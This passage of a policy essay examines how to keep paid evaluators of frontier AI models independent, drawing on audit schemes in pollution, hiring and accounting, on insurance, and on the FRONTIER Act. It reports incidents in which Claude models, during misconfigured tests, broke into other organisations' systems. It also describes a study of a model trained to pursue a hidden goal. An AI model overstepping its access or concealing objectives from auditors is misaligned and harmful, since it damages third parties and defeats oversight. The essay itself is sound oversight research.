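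Nervous companies are easier to persuade to join if they can withdraw quietly, and METR says the exercise gave it more direct access and editorial independence than earlier ones. An evaluator could keep some of that advantage by allowing quiet withdrawal only before testing begins. After that, the contract should let the evaluator announce that the work has ended, keep its evidence and publish its findings. The excerpts OpenAI published include no termination clause, so they don't show what happens to a tester's findings if OpenAI ends the work.

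### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

A law can require an audit and still let the audited company decide, in practice, whether anyone sees it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for racial and gender bias each year and must post a summary of the results.

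The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law does not prohibit employers from using software with a low ratio, but a low published ratio could help a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination.

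The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers software only if it influences the hiring decision enough, and outsiders can rarely tell how much a recruiter relies on a score. An employer that receives a bad audit can conclude that a human makes the real decision and not post the results.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or 4.6%, and notices to job applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell which of the other employers were breaking the law, since some may not have used hiring software at all. Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring software may meet that standard, but the same pattern would appear if employers with worse results kept them private.

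The city has done little to detect non-compliance with its rules on hiring software. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, staff misdirected 75% of them. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

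The city could make a missing audit easier to interpret by requiring every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no software covered by the law. Posting neither would then be a violation, and signing a false statement would be riskier than posting nothing. The city could also require auditors to send their results directly to the department, so that employers could not withhold bad ones. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a public register that records each evaluation when it begins.

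### Accidents during testing

An evaluator may also prefer not to publish findings about itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

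Anthropic, not the partner, reports finding the incidents and says it notified everyone affected. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while assembling material for METR, it noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. The victim of the January break-in may therefore have waited seven months or more to hear about it. The evaluator's mistake in that case came to light partly because METR, another evaluator, was due to examine the records.

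Some testers have disclosed incidents themselves. UK AISI published a report on an incident during its tests of Claude Mythos 5. METR searched its past evaluations and said in August that it had no evidence so far of agents hacking outsiders. In the same post, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. METR considered these near misses, so their disclosure is weak evidence of how readily an evaluator would admit to something worse. OpenAI has reported two incidents in tests run by third parties and is revising its rules on isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test, according to Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents*.

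In these cases, whoever found the problem seems to have decided what to disclose. This arrangement is fragile because the evaluator and the developer may both prefer silence. The evaluator could lose clients, and the developer would have to explain why its model broke into a third party's computer. Confidentiality terms could also give them an excuse not to disclose. Wording like that in OpenAI's excerpts makes an unreleased model's behavior during a test the developer's confidential information, so an evaluator might need written permission to tell the victim.

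Anthropic could search for the incidents because it had the transcripts. OpenAI sometimes agrees to keep no data from outside tests. This stops it from studying an evaluator's methods, but may leave the evaluator with the only record of its own accident. A contract with this term should require the evaluator to preserve its logs and let a third party inspect them after a suspected incident. It should also require whichever side discovers a break-in to notify the other side and the victim within a few days, and exempt that notice from every confidentiality clause.

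## Giving the choice and payment of evaluators to someone else

Better contract terms restrain a company that has already picked its evaluator. A more radical remedy is to have someone else pick and pay the evaluator. The strongest test of this was in Gujarat, India, where researchers and the pollution regulator changed how factories got their environmental audits.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

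In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and send the results to the regulator. On paper, a firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

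Many auditors charged so little that they were probably not doing the work. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose about half the plants at random and made four changes to their audits:

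- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

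Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

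The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. At the reformed plants, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

The reformed plants also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research centre, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

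Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Plants probably responded to accurate reports only when the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

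### Which change did the work

The experiment tested the four changes together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both the ordinary and the reformed systems at the same time, and the same firm was less likely to report compliance at a plant under the reformed system. This suggests that the reform changed how firms reported, and did not only attract honest ones.

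Paying auditors for accuracy seems to have had a separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when the new pay began. Since every auditor in the reformed group switched at once, something else that changed that season could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that the rechecks improved accuracy. After a surprise visit to one of its clients, an audit firm reported more accurately on plants that were still paying it directly.

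No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or the fixed fee. In the threshold formula, random assignment removes most of the lost business, L, because the plant can't replace its auditor, while rechecks raise M, the expected penalty for a miss. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. With rechecks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. With higher pay alone, auditors would keep the extra money or return it to the plants as kickbacks. With random assignment at a fee of 24,000 rupees, auditors couldn't afford to take the readings. A government that copied only one part should not expect an 80% improvement.

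Gujarat later adopted most of these changes. Since 2015, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, and the plants have paid a set fee. 3ie, an evaluation charity that supported the study, adds that academic auditors recheck the work. Neither organisation lists paying auditors for accuracy among the scheme's features. 3ie attributes the adoption partly to unusual politics, because the courts had imposed the audits, and because industry, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the old system was failing. AI developers may be harder to persuade to accept such a scheme.

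The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate its benefits at $7,300 per plant. They warn that the effects could fade after two years, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### From chimneys to AI models

Some AI evaluations are similar to chimney readings, which have a unit, a legal limit and a standard instrument. If an evaluator reports that a model gave dangerous instructions in 12 of 500 trials, a second team can run the same trials on the same version of the model. This may even be easier than rechecking pollution, because a stored model, unlike a factory's emissions, stays the same for ten days.

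Methods for deciding whether a model deceived its users are much less settled, so pay for accuracy could backfire. Suppose an evaluator invents a better test for deception and finds a problem, while the rechecking team uses the standard test and finds nothing. The evaluator would lose its bonus because it did better work. Accuracy pay should therefore cover only results that a second team can reproduce, with a flat fee for everything else.

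The improvement may also be smaller in AI evaluation. Many of Gujarat's auditors appear to have invented their readings. AI evaluators who favour a client are more likely to do so by resolving doubts in its favour, so there may be less false reporting to remove.

A neutral evaluator is of little use if the company can decline the evaluation, and even the reformed system depended on plants taking part. Around three in ten plants in both groups filed no audit in a given year, although the official penalty was closure.

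Proposals for AI would move the choice of evaluator, the payment or both. They differ in who could still put pressure on the evaluator.

| Proposal | Source of the money | Who picks the evaluator | Who could still apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers, under a formula | The fund's managers | Developers, if they influence the managers |
| Government commission | Taxpayers | A public agency | Politicians who control the agency |
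| Assignment | Usually the developer, at a set fee | A regulator or a lottery | The developer, by restricting access |
| Mandatory insurance | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer, especially after an accident |

### A fund that developers pay into

Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, each leading developer would be asked to give a fund perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would select and pay the evaluators.

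Pooling weakens any one developer's threat to withhold money. Suppose six developers contribute equally to a fund, and one stops paying after a harsh report. The fund loses a sixth of its income, and if it spreads the loss evenly among evaluators, each loses a sixth of what the fund pays it. In the earlier example, lost business would fall from 45 to 7.5, and the reporting threshold would fall from 0.55 to about 0.18.

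The main objection is that the developers might control the fund. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. If its managers quietly avoided evaluators that the industry disliked, the fund could be worse than separate contracts, because an evaluator that offended one developer might lose work from all six.

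To protect the evaluators' independence, the plan would have academics and nonprofits help set the criteria for evaluators, rotate evaluators working with a single company after a set period, and have the fund penalise companies that retaliated. How well these rules work would depend on the people enforcing them. A safer version would make the contributions a legal duty and give developers no vote on who gets the work. Developers may resent paying for inspectors they cannot choose, although factories in Gujarat now do so.

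Money would probably not be the fund's main limitation, because it could run out of qualified evaluators first. Kahn reports that AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes frontier audits, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, six contributions of $10 million would pay for about 130 people for a year, and six of $50 million would pay for about 650. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to assess frontier AI.

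### Evaluations commissioned by government

A government could pay evaluators from taxes and decide what they test. Some governments already do the testing themselves. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has far less. An agency could have its own staff do the most sensitive work, such as tests involving weapons, and hire private evaluators for the rest.

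The cost would be modest. At AVERI's rate, ten people working for three months would cost about $1.2 million, so four such evaluations a year at each of six developers would cost about $28 million, not counting computing. Unstable funding is a bigger worry, because a legislature can cut a small budget as easily as a large one, and evaluators who depend on an annual vote have a reason to please the people voting. Multi-year contracts would reduce this pressure, as would a levy on developers paid directly to the agency.

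The agency would also need enough experts to write the brief and judge the work, though fewer than it would need to run the tests. A buyer that can't tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one will tend to accept the cheapest bid. Gujarat's old audit market was an extreme example of what cheap bids can produce.

Politics is the hardest problem. Governments buy AI companies' products, sometimes quarrel with the companies, and want their own AI industries to succeed. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Whatever the merits of that decision, if the same administration commissioned an evaluation of Anthropic, readers might reasonably question its impartiality. Governments can also have a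 financial interest in the findings, as Medicare does when its auditors recover money.

Several governments could commission evaluations together, so that no single government's quarrels or favourites decide the result. In a small precedent, Britain, Japan, the European Commission and six other governments announced a joint evaluation of AI agents in July 2025. The commissioning agency would also need a duty to publish, because otherwise it might know about a dangerous model while the public did not. Brundage and colleagues found that public reports on government-led assessments were uncommon and limited, although the UK institute published more than most.

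### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

Under assignment, the developer can still pay for the evaluation but does not choose the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Weil says that developers would typically select and pay these IVOs, as they would under a Connecticut law passed this spring that lets the state approve up to five IVOs for a pilot. Either scheme could instead let the government choose the IVO and set its fee.

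AI may not have enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and more of them wanted the new work than the researchers could use. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. AI evaluators also specialise, so a simple lottery could assign SecureBio's biologists to test a model for deception. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already allows for a shortage, because it requires outside evaluations only where developers can find qualified assessors.

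Assigning evaluators by lottery works even when there are very few of them. A draw among three would stop a developer from picking the one likely to be most lenient. A regulator could hold a separate draw for each specialty and exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. Assignment helps even if only one evaluator qualifies, since the developer can't replace it with a more lenient one.

Fathom leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. A single IVO would end shopping for lenient verdicts, but it would leave nobody to give a second opinion.

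A drawback of a lottery is that a careful evaluator gets no more work than a mediocre one. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that, even in Gujarat's old market, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. A purely random draw would remove that reward. The regulator could still reward accuracy by weighting the draw towards evaluators whose earlier results had held up when rechecked.

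Changing evaluators every year would also waste a lot of effort, because each new team would have to learn how the developer trains, stores and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits. For AI, a single nonrenewable term of perhaps three years would give the team time to learn without making it worry about being renewed.

An assigned evaluator needs a legal right to see models, records and staff, because the developer did not invite it. Without that right, the developer could give evaluators it liked more access and delay the rest. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without good reason, auditors draw an adverse inference, which means counting the missing evidence against the company. This gives the company a reason to cooperate, although it may still prefer being vaguely suspected of a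 fault to having one documented.

### Insurers as the payer

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. The developer would pay a premium, and the insurer would assess the risk with its own staff or hire an evaluator. If the developer harmed someone, the insurer would pay. The insurer would therefore have a reason to want an accurate report, because it would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose customers to cheaper rivals if it exaggerated it.

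Insurers have paid for safety testing before. Underwriters Laboratories, which now charges manufacturers, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed honest advice about electricity. American car insurers still fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on crash safety. Weil proposes that AI insurance policies last a year and cover the whole developer, with a new assessment whenever the developer does something significant, such as starting a larger training run.

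Having insurers pay for evaluations depends on the law making developers pay for the harm they cause. If a developer owes its victims nothing, its insurer has no claims to cover and no reason to pay for an evaluation. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, told California's advisers that insurance probably will not work without liability.

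Even with liability, an insurer wants to reduce claims, which does not always reduce harm. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives an example from cyber insurance. After some break-ins, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because a written account could become evidence of negligence. An evaluator paid by an insurer could face the same pressure after an AI accident. Trout proposes disclosure rules and clearer liability, including liability without proof of negligence for some catastrophes.

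### Whether insurers can price rare disasters

Insurers are mostly withdrawing from AI coverage. CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which would pay only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion lawsuit settlement.

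CSIS thinks the most basic obstacle is that insurers cannot see how customers use AI or whether their safety controls exist. Fortune (2026) similarly says that insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. Insurers may therefore need independent evaluations to be available before they will become the main buyers of them. A pooled fund or a government might have to pay for the first few years of evaluations.

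Trout is more optimistic, and his best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, with very little accident data, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. This turned out to be roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he finished the research before joining. Reactors also changed much more slowly than AI models do. Trout accepts that this is a real difficulty, but points out that testing a live AI system is cheap compared with testing a reactor to its limits.

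Even an insurer that estimated the probability correctly would value evaluations less than society does, because it can lose only the money it has. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer can pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, while the insurer's expected loss is $10 million. An evaluation that led the developer to halve the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $5 million a year to the insurer, so the insurer would refuse to pay $6 million a year for it.

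Weil concedes most of this. He says that for the most extreme risks, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, so he would keep public oversight of those risks and require insurers to publish their risk assessments. He argues that precautions such as tighter containment and closer monitoring of AI agents reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. This is plausible for break-ins by AI agents but less convincing for dangers that produce few small accidents before a large one.

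The insurer also might not look closely at all. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) studies this in a model of professional firms that use AI, such as radiology groups, rather than AI developers. A firm whose staff can still catch the machine's errors can signal this by promising to compensate clients for any error that gets through, because the promise would cost an incompetent firm more. But if an insurer covers part of the promise and charges every firm the same premium, that part costs both kinds of firm the same, so clients can't use it to tell them apart.

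In the model, the range of jobs over which one such promise can separate good firms from bad ones has a maximum width proportional to

W + (1 + λ)qK

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's, λ is the insurer's mark-up and q is the chance that its audit reveals the firm's true competence. With W = 1.2, K = 1.8 and a 25% mark-up, the result is 1.2 without an audit and 3.45 with a perfect one. If q is zero, K drops out of the formula, so adding more of the insurer's money does not widen the range at all.

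The insured firms' customers gain from the audit because it helps them tell the firms apart, but the insurer earns nothing beyond its mark-up for providing this information. If the insurer decides how much to audit, it is therefore likely to audit less than those customers would want. The same could happen if a law required developers to carry a minimum amount of cover but left the assessment to insurers. Competition should help, since an insurer that did audit could offer the safest developers a lower price. It would help less if every developer had to join one pool at a standard rate. The law could also require a minimum standard of assessment, so that it did not rely on competition.

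Other arrangements would provide more money to cover losses or change who bears them. Trout favours a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI companies would own together. Each company would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to want its rivals properly checked. But the companies being evaluated would jointly control the insurer that pays the evaluators, which is also a weakness of a pooled fund.

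AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn regular interest but lose the money they put up if a defined disaster happens. Investors would want an evaluation before buying, but their financial interest in it would be limited to the value of the bond. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government scheme that would charge developers according to their risk. A government can cover far larger losses than an insurer, though Trout notes that not even a government could pay for a disaster that threatened human survival. The scheme would also bring back the problems of skill and politics.

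### Progress since *Frontier AI Auditing*

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* called for urgent research on alternatives to payment by the audited company, with progress by the end of the year. Its Appendix G lists several, including payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator, and an industry levy. Business customers in high-stakes fields such as medicine could also pay for evaluations of the models they use, although others could read the results for free, as with investor-paid credit ratings.

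The appendix gives particular attention to payment by insurers or regulators, because they have more reason to want an accurate report. It does not recommend a specific model, on the grounds that there is little evidence about how well any of them works. Two of the paper's contributors work for AIUC, which according to Kahn also helps fund AVERI, where the lead author works. AIUC would probably gain from a rule that made insurers the buyers of audits, so the paper deserves credit for recommending only research.

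Research has advanced since then, with Weil's detailed insurance proposal in July and Bauer's model in September, but practice has changed much less. Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors, and Weil says the same is true of the main bills on IVOs.

A regulator could produce some of the missing evidence without waiting for a new payment system. There are too few frontier developers to divide into two groups, as the researchers did with Gujarat's plants, but each developer has several evaluations a year. For each evaluation, a lottery could decide whether the developer or the regulator chose and paid the evaluator. A separate team could then grade all the test transcripts without knowing who had chosen and paid the evaluator. Six developers with four evaluations a year would provide 48 evaluations to compare in two years. A sample that small would reveal only a large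 bias, but it would probably reveal one as large as the bias in Gujarat.

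## Rechecks, licences and liability for evaluators

Letting someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator reduces L, the business the evaluator loses by reporting a problem. The other terms in the threshold formula are M, the evaluator's loss from missing a problem, and F, its loss from a false report. Both losses depend on someone discovering the error, and the usual tools differ in which errors they reveal.

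| Tool | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat test by a second evaluator | Yes, if the sample includes clean reports | Yes, if the sample includes reported problems |
| Seeded faults | Yes | Only if some test cases are known to be clean |
| Inspection by a public body | Yes, mainly where the evaluator skipped work | Rarely |
| Loss of licence | If misses are grounds for revocation | If false alarms are grounds too, which is less usual |
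| Liability | When someone suffers harm and sues | When the evaluated company sues over a damaging report |

### Repeat tests by a second evaluator

The rechecks in Gujarat compared one pollution reading with another. An AI evaluation more often produces a list of faults, so a second evaluator has to estimate how many the first one missed. Ecologists make a similar estimate when they want to know how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

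Suppose evaluator A reports 20 faults in a model. Evaluator B, working separately, reports 15, 10 of which are also on A's list. B therefore found half of the faults on A's list. If all faults are equally easy to find, B probably found about half of all the faults, so there are about 30 in total and A missed about 10. A third team can retest the faults that appear on only one list. Any that it can't reproduce are probably false alarms and should come off the lists before anyone estimates the total.

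The estimate will be too low if A and B tend to miss the same faults, for example because both use the same AI model to read transcripts. If A had found all 15 of the faults that B found, the estimated total would have been 20, implying that A missed nothing.

Repeating every evaluation roughly doubles the cost, so a regulator would probably check a sample. In the earlier example, an evaluator with lost business of 45 needed an M of 540 to report at the right threshold. If the regulator rechecks one report in five, and a recheck finds a miss 80% of the time, a miss has a 16% chance of being discovered. The penalty would then need to be 3,375, more than 37 times the value of the contract renewal. Rechecking every report would reduce the required penalty to 675.

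The second evaluator might hope to win clients by finding fault with a rival's work. But AI evaluation is a small field, and an evaluator that knows its rival may check its own work next year has a reason to be lenient.

### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is one planted on purpose, so that whoever marks the evaluator's work already knows it is there. Airports test security screeners this way. Their X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices.

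Researchers have also seeded a fault in an AI model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate the model. Three teams found the goal. The fourth failed, and it could use the model only as an outside customer would, without access to its training data or internal workings. A seeded fault can therefore test whether a contract gives an evaluator enough access, as well as whether the evaluator is competent.

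One fault isn't enough to measure an evaluator's miss rate, and even 20 give only a rough estimate. An evaluator that finds 14 of 20 has missed 30%, but its true miss rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. A regulator would need to pool results from several evaluations before punishing anyone.

To measure false alarms, a test must include clean cases as well as seeded faults, but it is hard to be sure that a case is clean. If an evaluator reports deception in a transcript that the regulator thought was harmless, either of them could be wrong.

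Planting many faults can also make an evaluator look better than it is. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A human evaluator reading thousands of transcripts with few faults may also miss more of them, so a test in which half the transcripts contain a fault could understate the evaluator's usual miss rate.

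A regulator that plants faults to test an evaluator usually needs the developer's help to alter a model or its records, and a developer that wants a favourable report could tell the evaluator where to look. The regulator could reduce this risk by planting faults in copies of transcripts and keeping the list to itself. The evaluator may still learn what planted faults tend to look like and neglect other kinds.

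### Inspections of financial auditors

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely checked one another's work through peer review. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinions.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it could not, because some countries refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors' clients were foreign companies that trade in the United States. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive, reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and had clients that manipulated their earnings less.

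This is good evidence that the possibility of inspection makes auditors report more problems, but weaker evidence that it makes them report more accurately. An auditor worried about inspectors might warn about a healthy client, because an inspector is much more likely to criticise a missing warning than an unnecessary one. Countries that refuse inspections may also differ in other ways that affect auditors.

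Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied how investors responded to audit inspections. Inspections began to affect different companies' audits at different times, so the researchers could compare companies before and after the change. Markets reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings once the inspections applied, which suggests that investors found the figures more believable. Unnecessary warnings alone would not obviously have had that effect.

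*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) cites a review of the research which found that public inspectors and peer reviewers can both improve audits, but that the evidence on which works better is mixed.

Inspections are also vulnerable to leaks. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then revised their paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. A regulator that rechecks AI evaluations would have the same problem if evaluators could find out which ones it had chosen, which might happen in a field where most people know each other.

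Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Until it exists, they want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for published studies of how good the audits are.

### Deciding in advance how much to check

Gao and colleagues use a model to explain why a government inspector might be more useful than peer reviewers, even though peer reviewers usually know more about where an audit is likely to have gone wrong.

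In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An auditor always passes a good one, and the probability that it catches a bad one depends on the auditor's effort. If the auditor passes the investment, a checker acting for investors decides how thoroughly to verify the result. If the checker discovers that the auditor passed a bad investment, the auditor pays a penalty.

Suppose a bad investment would cost investors 80 and the penalty is also 80. Catching bad investments with probability x costs the auditor 50x², and verifying with probability x costs the checker the same. The model's equations then give these results:

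| Checker | Auditor catches a bad investment | Checker catches one that the auditor passed | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expertise, decides after the audit | 15% | 37% | 46% |
| No expertise, commits before the audit | 19% | 48% | 58% |
| Perfect expertise, decides after the audit | 32% | 80% | 86% |

The first two checkers know equally little, but the second makes the auditor work harder by committing in advance to a higher rate of checks. A checker who decides after the audit will check less to save money, because checking can no longer make the auditor more careful. The auditor expects this and does less too.

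An expert has a different advantage in that it can concentrate on the reports that look wrong. Gao and colleagues find that investors should prefer the expert if its information is good enough. Commitment becomes relatively more attractive when checking is expensive or when the auditor responds strongly to penalties.

This favours fixing the number of rechecks in advance for AI evaluation, where a recheck can take weeks and a reviewer may have little idea beforehand which report is wrong. However, the model covers only missed problems. Its auditors never fail a good investment, and nobody checks a negative report. If a real regulator rechecked only favourable reports, an evaluator could avoid rechecks by always reporting a problem.

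### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would combine licences, inspection and limits on liability. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would create two audits for companies that build such models.

The first is an annual compliance audit, which applies to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The developer hires an outside auditor to check whether it has followed its own published safety framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the records and staff it reasonably needs, but the developer can forbid it to copy documents or take notes. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30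 days of receiving it.

The second audit applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must retain an IVO licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's precautions are good enough, as well as whether the developer followed them. It reports at least every six months. If it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must say so within seven days.

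The ban on contingent fees covers only compliance audits. For IVOs, the bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing sources of income. An IVO must also demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to get a licence, which conflicts somewhat with being hired by AI developers. The Under Secretary could solve this with strict rules on fees and reappointment, but an Under Secretary who cared less about the problem could leave the rules weak. Congress could extend the ban to IVOs, and there seems to be no good reason not to.

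### Which way the clauses push

| Clause | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retains its own IVO | More under-reporting | It can replace a strict IVO |
| Pay for the compliance audit may not depend on the result | Removes one cause of bias in either direction | The auditor may still hope for reappointment |
| The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time | Less under-reporting | The developer cannot hold back a finished report |
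| The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the fault | More over-reporting | A warning protects the licence |
| The IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours | Mixed | The duty discourages silence, but a referral could shut down a client's model |
| Victims of a catastrophe cannot sue the IVO except for wilful misconduct | More under-reporting | A miss costs it less |

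The revocation clause is probably the most powerful of these. An IVO can keep its licence after a failure only if it had identified the fault, had recommended an adequate remedy, and can show that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out that remedy. An IVO that raises a false alarm faces no comparable penalty. It may lose its licence if it departs from its approved methods or knowingly misrepresents something, but it does neither by reporting an honest worry about something very unlikely.

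An IVO could most easily satisfy both the government and its client by giving a favourable overall verdict with a long list of minor recommendations. Suppose it has 100 doubts, each with a 2% chance of being a real fault. Listing them all protects its licence and may not annoy the developer much, since none is prominent. About two of the 100 would be real faults, but the developer has only 14 days to say how it will respond to all of them, and the IVO then has seven days to decide whether those responses are adequate. The bill limits this tactic by requiring an adequate remedy for each fault, so a vague disclaimer would not protect anyone.

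A ranked list, in which the IVO had to give each concern a probability and a severity, would help more. The Under Secretary could then check over several years whether about 2% of the concerns rated at 2% turned out to be real. This would show whether an IVO was padding its reports, at least for faults common enough to count.

An IVO can also keep its licence while a model it evaluates stays dangerous. The bill requires a developer to describe how it will respond to recommendations, but doesn't clearly require the developer to follow them, although later regulations might. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

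The threat of revocation also depends on someone discovering the problems an IVO missed. An incident might reveal them. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an earlier finding, but it sets no minimum number, and the same IVO could do it. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the Under Secretary is a checker who decides afterwards whether to check. A stronger clause would commit the government to having a different IVO repeat one report in five, chosen at random. If six developers qualified and each had two reports a year, that would mean two or three rechecks a year.

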